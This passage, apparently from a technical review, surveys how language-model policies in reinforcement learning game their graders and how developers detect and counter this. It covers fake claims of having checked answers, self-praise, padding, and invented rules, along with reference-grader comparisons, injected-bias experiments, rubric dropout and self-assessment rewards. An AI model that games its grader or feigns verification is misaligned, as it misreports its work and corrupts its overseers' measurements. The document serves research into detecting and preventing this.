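In the earlier worked example, a policy that solved 40 per cent of its problems raised its expected reward from 0.41 to 0.56 just by claiming to have checked every answer. Under the same grader, a policy that made no such claims would also earn 0.56 if it solved about 57 per cent of the problems. A developer therefore needs a measurement other than reward to tell whether a policy is solving more problems or only claiming to have checked its answers.

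### Comparing the reward with a reference grade

Developers usually notice the behaviour by comparing the reward with a reference grade. In the example, an exact check of the final answers would give 0.40 both before and after the policy learned to make the claim, so the gap between the reward and the reference grade would widen from 0.01 to 0.16. Huang and colleagues used this method, with GPT-4o as the reference grader, to discover that their policy was producing lone braces.

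*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* makes the comparison more sensitive by restricting it to newly credited rubric criteria. Every 25 training steps, the researchers list the criteria that the training grader credits but did not credit at the previous checkpoint. Three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then judge the same responses. The exploitation rate is the share of the new credits, weighted by points, that all three models reject. It excludes errors that the training grader made from the start. For example, if the training grader newly credits ten criteria worth equal points and all three models reject four of them, the rate is 40 per cent.

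The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with a weak grader and a strong one.

| Training grader | Exploitation rate, medicine (%) | Exploitation rate, science (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39 to 65 | rose from 63 to 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15 to 21, no upward trend | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising while the panel's grade levelled off. Scores on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, support the panel's grades. The medical policy trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader reached 0.316. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader in much the same way.

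However, the panel may be wrong. When the researchers compared the models with medical and science experts, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader the panel was meant to check, scored just over 80, so the panel was no closer to the experts. The researchers say they cannot rule out that some of the close agreement between the panel and the strong grader comes from shared mistakes. If both the training grader and the reference grader accept a claim of checking, no gap appears between their scores. Liu and colleagues' policy, for example, invented rules to justify its refusals, and its training reward and reference grade rose together.

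The panel also applied the same rubric as the training grader, so its scores could not reflect anything the rubric left out. The researchers had the panel compare the medical policy trained with the strong grader against the original model, once with the rubric and once without. Both comparisons had a clear winner on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the panel preferred the trained policy when it used the rubric and the original model when it did not. Without the rubric, it rated the trained policy's responses as more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90 per cent of the rubric points were for including something. A criterion such as "the response verifies its result" would also reward inclusion, and a reference grader could credit a sentence about verification as the training grader does.

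### Using the policy's own probabilities

Running three large models at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also proposes a metric, the self-internalization gap, that needs only the policy and the rubric. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary behaviour resembles its behaviour when it is given the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each response, first with the rubric and then without it. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is

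$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

For example, if the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. If training raises the first average to −0.7 and doesn't change the second, the gap shrinks to −0.1. The policy has become more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it knew the criteria.

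In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's grade, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak grader, the gap stopped closing or widened again partway through training, and its best point came within 100 steps of the best panel grade. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no indication that training should stop.

A decline in the responses written with the rubric does not seem to explain why the gap closed. In the two weak-grader runs, where such a decline was most likely, the panel's grade for those responses stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Growing length does not explain it either, since responses lengthened most under the weak grader, where the gap stopped closing.

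The practical benefit in these runs was small. For the medical policies of three sizes, stopping at the gap's best point would have given a panel grade at most 0.13 per cent below the best, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 per cent below for stopping at the highest training reward. The researchers also trained only one policy in each configuration.

The method shows that a policy has stopped moving towards the rubric, but not what it has learned instead. It could also miss feigned verification. If a rubric requires verification, a policy that has the rubric may write that it has verified the result when it has not, despite the prompt's instruction to remain truthful. The gap would then close as the policy learned to feign checks without the rubric.

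### Adding a known bias to a grader

With an ordinary grader, nobody knows exactly when exploitation began, so researchers cannot tell whether a detector found it at the right time. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gets around this with a training environment called CHERRL, in which the researchers add the bias themselves. One judge grades each response against the rubric. A second looks for a chosen feature and adds a bonus:

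$$R_{\text{training}} = R_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where b is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it does not. The policy trains on the sum, while the researchers record the clean grade separately. Both judges are the same model, Qwen3.5-27B.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset. They tried four bonuses: for certain words, a fixed format, a tone of good wishes and self-praise. The self-praise included closing statements that the response complied with the request, much like the sentence about meeting the rubric in Wang and colleagues' experiment. These statements are assertions of correctness rather than feigned checks. Because the researchers chose to reward them, the experiment shows how a policy exploits such a bias but not how common the bias is in real graders.

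The researchers counted a training step as the onset of exploitation if it met two conditions. First, the gap between the training reward and the clean grade, averaged over all responses, had to be large enough. Since the bonus is 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of the responses earned it. Second, a text-matching rule had to find the shortcut in a large enough share of the responses with a training reward of at least 0.99. The researchers smoothed both measurements over five steps and combined three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for the shortcut (15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent), which gave twelve possible onsets for each run. They used the most frequent one as the reference and reported the earliest and latest as a range.

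The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. On VerInstruct, the use of certain words took hold at step 116, but self-praise only at step 478. Once a shortcut took hold, it spread by at least 40 per cent within 100 steps in every run except the one with a format bonus. A policy can evidently behave well for hundreds of steps under a biased grader and then change within a few checkpoints.

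The table shows how the policies scored afterwards on IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark close to their training task. A dash marks a bonus that the policy did not exploit.

| Reward used in training | IFBench, after VerInstruct | HealthBench, after HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean grade only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
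| Bonus for format | 27.3 | – |
| Bonus for tone | – | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Self-praise did the most damage on both, but a developer who relied on a general benchmark might have missed it. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of responses, the VerInstruct policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained with the clean grade. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge favoured the same patterns.

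### Why did self-praise take hold so late?

The CHERRL researchers explain the timing by how often each shortcut accompanied good work early in training. For the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, they calculated an odds ratio. If B means that a response contains the shortcut and T means that its clean grade is above 0.5,

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{P(B \mid T)\,/\,(1 - P(B \mid T))}{P(B \mid \text{not } T)\,/\,(1 - P(B \mid \text{not } T))}$$

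Suppose 5 per cent of successful responses and 9 per cent of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise. The odds are 5 to 95 and 9 to 91, so the odds ratio is about 0.53. Because the ratio is below 1, self-praise is more common in failures. Updates that reinforce good responses then tend to make it rarer, and the bonus has to overcome this effect.

| Dataset | Bonus | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
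| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each dataset, a higher ratio goes with an earlier onset, though three runs per dataset is thin evidence. The researchers say the relation also holds with other bonuses, but their figures don't show this across the two datasets. With a bonus of 0.3, for example, the words on HealthBench had a lower ratio than the format on VerInstruct (0.79 against 0.88) but took hold earlier, at step 133 instead of 316. The ratio also doesn't account for how common a shortcut is to begin with. The researchers suspect that the policy failed to exploit the other two bonuses because it rarely produced the features those bonuses rewarded.

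The explanation is consistent with Egashira and colleagues' result for "let me verify", a phrase that tended to appear in worse-than-average responses and that their policy dropped. The association could be reversed on other problems. If a policy's correct solutions often contain real checks, claims of checking will have a high odds ratio, and training could spread the wording early. A developer who has reference answers can calculate this ratio in the first steps of training, before the reward looks unusual.

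### Can an agent find the onset in the training logs?

Finding the onset in CHERRL requires the clean grade and knowledge of which shortcut to look for, and a developer would normally have neither. The researchers therefore built an agent, a language model with tools for reading and analysing files, that works from ordinary training logs. It receives the step number, prompt, response, total score and rubric. In successful searches, it compares early and late responses, guesses at a shortcut, counts how often the shortcut appears at different steps, and then examines the steps where the count rises.

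The table compares the agent with a simpler monitor, both running on Qwen3.5-plus. The monitor reads three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judges each step separately.

| Run | Range for the onset | Agent's estimate | Simple monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478–492 | 482 | 332 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301–443 | 383 | 283 |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 115–161 | 132 | 169 |
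| HealthBench, self-praise | 460–466 | 454 | No alarm |
| HealthBench, certain words | 91–95 | 86 | No alarm |
| HealthBench, tone | 68–79 | 75 | No alarm |

Four of the agent's estimates fell within the range, and the other two were five and six steps early. General coding agents also detected exploitation in every run but were less precise about when it began. One estimated that self-praise on HealthBench began at step 158, about 300 steps too early, because it attributed the exploitation to the growing length of the responses.

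The agent's searches cost about five cents per run at the prices the researchers paid. But the searches were retrospective, so the agent could compare the start of a run with later responses, in which the shortcut was already everywhere. Estimating from a finished log that the shortcut began at step 482 is much easier than detecting it at that step during training. An exploratory version on another model compared only the first and last checkpoints of the VerInstruct run that used the word bonus. It recognised the exploitation but placed the onset at the final step, 631, instead of around step 116.

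All six runs contained exploitation, so the test could not measure false alarms, and a program that flagged every log would also have missed none. The agent could also misidentify the shortcut after locating its onset. When run on another Qwen model, it placed the onset of self-praise on HealthBench at step 459, one step from the reference, but it described the shortcut as a formatting template, which would have led a developer to fix the wrong part of the grader.

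### Testing the grader before training

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* checks graders for problems before training begins. For the task of explaining access decisions, the researchers wrote test explanations whose true scores a program could calculate. Some gave exactly the right reasons, some gave only half of them, and some cited every feature of the request. Others had the wrong decision, no reasons, or only irrelevant ones. They then measured two things about each grader.

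The first is selection error, the probability that the grader gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations with different true scores, with a tie counting as half. A grader that chose at random would have a selection error of 0.5. The second is whether the grader's scores are, on average, higher than the true scores (optimistic) or lower (pessimistic).

For a grader that only accepts or rejects answers, selection error has a simple form. If it accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, and judges each independently, then

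$$S = (1-t)f + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[tf + (1-t)(1-f)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 - (t - f)\big]$$

The grader in the worked example has a selection error of 0.05 when the wrong answers are plain and 0.175 when they include a claim to have checked the work. An audit would therefore find the weakness only if some of its wrong answers included that claim.

The sign matters because an optimistic grader can reward something the policy is able to do more of, such as citing extra features, while a pessimistic one mostly wastes good attempts. In the first set of training runs, the resulting loss of faithfulness roughly followed

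$$\text{loss} \approx \beta \, S \, u$$

where u is the share of training steps in which the rewards within a group differed, which a short trial run can estimate. The coefficient β was 1.81 for optimistic graders and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first policy that learned to pad under the sufficiency reward, S was 0.209 and u was 0.547. The formula gives a loss of 0.207, and the measured loss was 0.204.

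This match is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers fitted the formula to finished runs, including this one. When they repeated the experiment with a second training program, the coefficients fell to about 0.57 and 0.18. Optimistic graders still did more damage for the same selection error. The audit therefore gave some indication of which graders were dangerous, but not of how much harm they would do.

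The direction of a judge's bias can also change with the test material. The language model judge scored the test explanations slightly too low on average but the policy's own first explanations too high. This bias turned out to be harmless, as the audit's low selection error had suggested.

An audit of this kind needs examples of known quality, and it covers only the tricks that someone thought to include. Here the researchers had designed the flaws in the rewards and knew to test padding. Huang and colleagues tested mathematics graders in a similar way with thirteen trick answers, but the results did not predict which grader the policy would exploit.

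### What about feigned checks in mathematics?

None of these three studies tested its method on feigned checks in mathematics, where reference answers make part of the detection easier. If false claims of checking earn rewards for wrong answers, a program that compares final answers with the reference answers will show accuracy falling behind the reward.

Comparing reward with accuracy does not reveal feigned verification when the answer is right, because a policy could add a false claim of checking to every correct solution without creating a gap between the two.

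The log-reading agent could notice that phrases like "I checked this by substitution" had become more common, but a policy that is learning to check its work would produce the same trend. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote more about verification as it became more accurate. To tell the two cases apart, the agent would need the chain of thought or a record of tool calls, but its logs in the CHERRL experiment contained neither.

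A developer who has those records could sample responses at each checkpoint, find the ones that claim a check, and count how many of the claimed checks were never done. Phrase matching could find candidates and regrading could show whether the claims earned credit, as Wang and colleagues used both methods on their policy. The sample has to be large enough to catch the behaviour early. If 2 per cent of responses contain a feigned check, a random sample of 100 has a 13 per cent chance of including none, compared with about 0.2 per cent for a sample of 300.

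## Which changes to the grader or the reward make real checks pay?

In the earlier worked example, a policy solves 40 per cent of its problems. The grader accepts correct answers at rate t, wrong answers that claim a check at rate f₁, and wrong answers without that claim at rate f₀. The policy gains 0.6 × (f₁ − f₀) in reward by claiming a check and a further 0.15 × (t − f₁) by actually making one. Most remedies try to lower f₁ to f₀, so that the claim alone adds no reward. DeepSeek has also tried rewarding a policy for finding a mistake, even one it cannot repair.

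### Limiting what the grader receives

Giving the grader only the extracted answer removes the reward for claims in the reasoning, but this works only for tasks with short answers that the grader can compare with a reference. The policy can still write a claim in the answer field. Before the model grader reads the field, a program could reject any answer that contains sentences, much as the *Gaia2* developers added a style check. The program would need exceptions for answers such as "no solution".

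Another option for mathematics is to leave the question out of the grader's prompt. Without the question, Qwen2.5-72B rejected nearly all the empty openings that Zhao and colleagues tried. Qwen2.5-7B improved less, and still accepted the single word "Solution" on 22.2 per cent of MATH problems, down from 31.0 per cent. The researchers measured only false positives with this prompt, so it is unknown how many correct answers the graders wrongly rejected.

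Developers can still withhold the chain of thought from a grader that has to read the whole visible response. This keeps the reasoning useful as evidence but makes false claims in the response harder to catch. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* notes that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone, but that researchers worry changes in training could undermine it.

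OpenAI, like Anthropic, has exposed models' chains of thought to graders. This happened in some of the training of its recent models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's own analysis of the consequences.

A developer can still use the withheld reasoning to count feigned checks. But if the developer lowers the reward for each response caught this way, the reasoning affects the reward again, and the policy may learn to write reasoning that looks like a substitution. Using the count to decide whether the grader needs fixing puts less direct pressure on the reasoning.

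### Retraining the grader on empty openings

Zhao and colleagues also trained graders to reject the openings. They started with 160,000 examples from earlier work, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a label from Qwen2.5-72B. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution, kept only its first sentence and labelled that sentence incorrect. A typical example was a statement that "we need to find the mode, median, and average" of some donations. None of the added sentences matched any of the ten strings used for testing.

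The table compares three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first two numeric columns give the average acceptance rate for the ten strings and the highest rate for any one string on any question set. Kappa measures agreement with human judgements on 500 ordinary responses, and VerifyBench-Hard is a public test of graders.

| Training as a grader | Average accepted (%) | Highest (%) | Kappa | VerifyBench-Hard accuracy (%) |
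|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 | 80.2 |
| 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1 | 11.5 | 0.91 | 82.5 |
| The same plus 20,000 openings | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.90 | 84.4 |

Much of the improvement came before the researchers added any openings. On the three mathematics collections, the grader trained on ordinary examples already accepted at most 0.1 per cent of the strings on average. The openings helped mainly on NaturalReasoning, where the average fell from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent. The untrained model had a different prompt, which may explain part of the earlier improvement.

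The results don't suggest that the openings made the grader worse at ordinary grading. But agreement and accuracy count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections together, so they don't show whether the grader rejected more correct answers. Zhao and colleagues also didn't train a policy against the new graders. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned grader also looked better than its predecessor until a policy exploited it.

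It is unclear whether this training would protect against "I checked this by substitution" at the end of a wrong solution. All the added examples are single opening sentences, most of them with no answer. The grader could have learned to reject them because they lack an answer, which would not help with a wrong answer followed by a claim to have checked it. Or it may have learned to compare the final answer with the reference, in which case the claim would make no difference. Only a test with closing claims could distinguish these possibilities.

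The same method could produce training data for closing claims of having checked the work. A developer could take wrong solutions, add such a claim to half of them and label them all incorrect. The data would also need correct solutions with and without the claim, all labelled correct. Otherwise, the grader could learn to treat the claim as a sign of error and reject solutions that honestly report a check.

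A stricter grader often rejects more correct answers, but it can still make real checks more valuable. In the example, a real check adds 0.15 × (t − f₁), so it gains value whenever f₁ falls by more than t does. If the grader accepted 85 per cent of correct answers instead of 95, and 10 per cent of wrong answers with a claim instead of 30, the check's value would rise from 0.0975 to 0.1125. The claim's value would fall from 0.15 to 0.03 if f₀ stayed at 0.05. However, if the grader rejects correct answers because of their form, GRPO still pushes the policy away from that form.

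### Requiring evidence for each criterion

Rubric graders need a different remedy because there may be no reference answer. One possibility is to give credit only where the grader can point to the required content. Wang and colleagues used this rule to regrade the policy that claimed to have derived a Boltzmann distribution. They used a more detailed version to evaluate all their policies with GPT-4o-mini.

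In the detailed version, GPT-4o-mini gives two verdicts on each criterion: whether an ordinary grader would accept it, and whether the response still deserves the credit when shortcuts aimed at the grader are ignored. The prompt lists several shortcuts, including unsupported statements that the response is correct or complete, plans it never carries out, and padding. GPT-4o-mini must cite a numbered line of the response and quote its supporting evidence exactly, and a script then checks that the quotation appears on that line. Criteria about the response as a whole don't need a quotation.

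The script can confirm that a passage exists but not that it supports the criterion. For the missing derivation, the grader could quote "the final Boltzmann distribution is derived", and the script would find it. The grader would still have to detect that this sentence mentions a derivation without giving one. In the original regrading, nearly all of the drop in score came from the stricter prompt, not from checking the quotations. But that prompt introduced both the requirement to quote and the instruction to ignore unsupported claims, so the requirement may itself have made the grading more careful.

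The detailed prompt is also meant to protect honest reports. Under its rules, GPT-4o-mini must not penalise summaries or completed derivations, or let a self-certifying sentence cancel real evidence elsewhere in the response. For example, a response that works through a substitution and then mentions it should keep its credit. This is safer than penalising every sentence about correctness, but it still depends on the grader's judgement.

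Wang and colleagues applied these rules to finished responses, not to the training reward. A policy trained against them might supply real derivations, or it might learn to write formulas that look like evidence. The rules would also slow training. During training, the grader returned only true or false for each criterion and could write at most 512 tokens. Copying evidence for many criteria would take more text for each of the eight responses in a group. The researchers had more success changing how they prepared the policy, since distillation kept the flagged claims rare under the original grader.

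### Adding criteria against self-evaluation

A rubric can also subtract points for self-praise. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes RIFL, a method by He and colleagues that adds to the rubric a fixed set of negative criteria for known failures. Someone has to write these criteria, and they cover only failures already noticed.

The size of the penalty matters. If a criterion gives 10 points for a derivation, the grader wrongly accepts a claim in place of the derivation, and a new criterion subtracts 5 points for self-evaluation, the response still gains 5 points.

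| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| No derivation, no claim | 0 |
| No derivation, claims to have done it | 5 |
| Derivation, with a true statement that it is complete | 5 |
| Derivation, no statement | 10 |

The false claim still increases the reward. Removing the incentive would take a penalty of at least 10 points, and an honest response that reports its own work would then earn nothing. The criterion therefore needs to penalize only unsupported claims, which again requires the grader to determine whether a claim is supported.

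Penalising known phrases can also train a policy to use others, much as Cheng and colleagues' policy developed new ways to repeat itself. A policy that loses points for "The response meets the rubric criteria" might switch to "The boundary cases all agree", which sounds more like mathematics and is harder for a phrase rule to catch.

Sometimes the rubric rewards a false claim over an honest admission. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had language models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question demanded a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence contained no such figure. The model-written rubric gave 15 points for not expressing uncertainty and 20 for answering "0.0%", on the grounds that no prevention trials existed. An answer of "0.0%" scored 100, while an honest statement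 that the evidence gave no probability scored 36. Training on this rubric would teach a policy to overclaim even if the grader applied it perfectly.

To test how often rubrics could be exploited, the researchers gave each one to another model and told it to write a high-scoring answer. They counted a rubric as exploited if this answer made unsupported claims and scored at least as high as the honest one. This happened on 8 to 26 per cent of 150 tasks, depending on which model had written the rubrics. On 45 harder tasks, the lowest rate was 36 per cent, whereas rubrics that faithfully followed the researchers' account of what the evidence allowed were never exploited. Model-written rubrics were still exploited more often than these when the prompt for writing them included general safety guidance.

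These figures do not predict what happens in training, because the attacking model could read the rubric and a policy normally cannot. They also depend on the final check for unsupported claims. Three versions of that check gave exploitation rates of 33, 76 and 67 per cent for one set of 45 rubrics, with the same answers and scores.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues leave the criteria as they are but randomly omit some of them from the reward at each training step. This is rubric dropout. If criterion k has weight wₖ, the grader's verdict on it is sₖ (1 for accepted, 0 for rejected), and mₖ is 1 when the criterion counts at that step and 0 when it does not, the reward is

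$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

All the responses in a group share the same selection of criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. Dropout is meant to stop a shortcut for satisfying one criterion, such as a standard heading for "well organised", from earning reward every time. The grader already judges all the criteria in one call, so dropout requires no extra calls.

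The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference grader. They did not train with the stronger reference grader because it cost about 20 times as much to run. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter policy on separate benchmarks, averaged over training steps 400 to 600. Overcredit is the percentage of criteria that the training grader accepted and the reference grader rejected.

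| Criteria dropped | Medicine: reference grade | Medicine: overcredit | Science: reference grade | Science: overcredit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.9 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 37.2 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On the science benchmark, the reference grade fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Dropout did little or no harm to performance on the training task. Smaller policies usually benefited too, but the best dropout rate varied. In medicine, dropping 60 per cent of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none, possibly because the remaining criteria no longer covered the important parts of an answer. Each condition had only one run.

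Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria both reward organisation, and each has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, both are dropped at the same step only 25 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised the reference grade further at every model size.

Neither version was a test of feigned verification, and there is a reason to expect dropout to work poorly against it. Yang and colleagues show that if each criterion drops out independently with probability d, a response's unscaled advantage u has

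$$\text{mean} = (1-d)\,u, \qquad \text{variance} = d(1-d)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where δₖ is the response's verdict on criterion k minus the group's average verdict. The mean only shrinks by a constant factor, which GRPO's rescaling removes. What changes is the noise, which is greatest when the advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion.

Suppose two responses each have an advantage of 5, and half the criteria drop out, so the mean advantage is 2.5 for both. The standard deviation is 2.5 for a response whose advantage comes from a single criterion of weight 10 with δ = 0.5, but 0.79 for one whose advantage comes from ten criteria of weight 1, each with δ = 0.5. A sentence such as "The response meets the rubric criteria" can raise the score on many criteria at once. Dropout would then affect that gain much as it affects the gain from a broad improvement in the answer.

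### Paying for an accurate self-assessment

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) changed how the policy is rewarded for assessing its own work. When Shao and colleagues asked a model to write a mathematical proof and analyse it in the same response, it tended to claim the proof was correct even when a separate grader easily found flaws.

They therefore trained the policy to follow each proof with a self-evaluation, which examines the key steps and ends with a score. A complete and rigorous proof deserves 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions deserves 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof deserves 0. A model grader, called the verifier, gives the proof its own score s on the same scale. The policy's score for itself is s′. The reward is

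$$R = R_{\text{format}}\,(0.76\,s + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = (1 - |s' - s|)\,q$$

R_format is 1 if the response follows the required format and 0 if it does not. The quality score q comes from meta-verification, which checks whether the flaws named in the self-evaluation exist and justify the score. Without this check, the policy could earn the self-assessment reward for a bad proof by scoring the proof 0 and inventing a flaw.

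Suppose a proof has a fatal gap, so s is 0. If the policy scores its proof as perfect, s′ is 1, R_Z is 0 and the total reward is 0. If it scores the proof 0 and correctly identifies the gap, R_Z is 1 and the total reward is 0.24. The table gives more cases, all in the required format.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's score for itself | Quality of the self-evaluation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
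| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0, with the real flaw | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0, with an invented flaw | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A policy receives a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and a higher one still for repairing the proof. A real check can therefore raise the reward even when it cannot improve the proof. Suppose a policy writes a correct proof 40 per cent of the time and a fatally flawed one otherwise. If it always claims success, its expected reward is 0.40. If it finds and reports every flaw but repairs none, it receives 0.24 for each flawed proof, so its expected reward is 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.544. If the reward depended only on the proof, the same checking would not increase it.

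GRPO can magnify this effect on hard problems. Suppose all eight proofs in a group have fatal flaws and only one response honestly identifies its flaw. That response gets a reward of 0.24 and the others get zero. Under the standard formula, its advantage is +2.65, the same as for a single correct answer under an exact verifier. In the earlier example, where no response solved the problem either, the credulous grader reinforced the feigned checks instead. If one of the other proofs were correct and recognised as such, the honest admission's advantage would fall to about +0.26, while the correct proof's would be about +2.57.

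### How well does the self-assessment reward work?

The trained model's assessments of its own proofs were useful. Shao and colleagues ran 32 separate attempts, with repeated revision, at each of 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the verifier, the proof that the model scored highest was significantly better than the average attempt. In a search that used more compute, human experts judged that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. When it did not fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real flaws in its proof.

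But these results do not isolate the effect of the self-assessment reward. Shao and colleagues report no run without that reward for comparison, and the improved verifier and the repeated revisions also contributed. The policy's prompt described the worst possible response as a wrong solution with a false or unchecked claim of correctness, and it included a warning that cheating would be penalized. The prompt alone may have made the model more candid.

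The reward also teaches the policy to predict the verifier's score, which may differ from the truth. Suppose the verifier gives a certain kind of flawed proof full marks with probability e and 0 otherwise, and the meta-verification gives full quality to any self-evaluation that agrees with the verifier. Then the expected rewards for a flawed proof are

$$R_{\text{claim success}} = e, \qquad R_{\text{admit flaw}} = 0.76e + 0.24(1-e)$$

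Claiming success brings a higher reward whenever e is above one half, so the policy is rewarded more for overlooking a flaw that the verifier usually misses. Giving more weight to the self-assessment would not change this threshold, because both responses receive the same credit for the proof.

For this reason, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to score the verifier's analyses of proofs, using mathematical experts' scores of both the proofs and the analyses. When they added the meta-verifier's scores to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's accuracy in scoring proofs stayed the same. However, the same meta-verifier measured that quality, so some of the increase could come from the verifier learning to satisfy it.

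The researchers also updated the verifier as the policy improved. They had it analyse each new proof many times, and each analysis that reported a flaw was then assessed several more times. If enough of the analyses giving the lowest score were confirmed, the proof received that score as its label. If no legitimate flaw was found, it received a 1. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgements. The process requires many model calls per proof, and it cannot catch a flaw that the verifier misses every time.

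The reward also does not reliably distinguish a real check from a feigned one when the proof is correct. The policy could write that it had tested a lemma on small cases without doing so, then give itself a 1. That score would match the proof's grade, and the meta-verification would have no reported flaw to refute. Requiring the policy to discuss key steps makes it harder to pass off an empty endorsement as analysis, but does not show that the policy examined those steps before finishing the proof.

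### Using checks that a program can confirm

A program can sometimes replace the grader's judgement, for instance by redoing a substitution that the policy has written out. For proofs, Shao and colleagues point to proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle, which accept a proof only if every step follows in a formal language, so the policy gets no credit for merely claiming that a lemma holds. But a person or program must translate the problem and the proof into that language, and an error in the translated problem could lead the proof assistant to accept a proof of the wrong statement. Searching for a formal proof can also require intensive computation, as it did when AlphaProof, a system built for formal proofs, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 Olympiad.

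If a policy uses tools, a developer could compare each run it claims with the tool log and give no reward to any response that claims a run missing from the log. This would penalise feigned checks even when the final answer is right. The comparison would not have to catch every feigned check. In the worked example, a feigned check earns 0.56 on average and a plain response earns 0.41. If the comparison catches a share c of feigned checks, regardless of whether the answer is right, they earn 0.56 × (1 − c) on average, which is less than 0.41 once c exceeds about 27 per cent.

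False alarms can also discourage honest reporting. In the same example, a real check earns 0.6575 if the policy reports it and 0.545 if it does not. If the comparison wrongly flags more than about 17 per cent of honest reports, the policy earns more by checking without reporting it. Incomplete logs, such as those *Hearsay* describes, could cause these false alarms.

Rewarding every logged check could instead lead a policy to run a test that always passes, or to keep checking until it had no time left to finish, as the video-editing agent did. Using the log only to reject false claims avoids rewarding the number of checks. Running a test then raises the policy's expected reward only when the result is likely to improve its answer.
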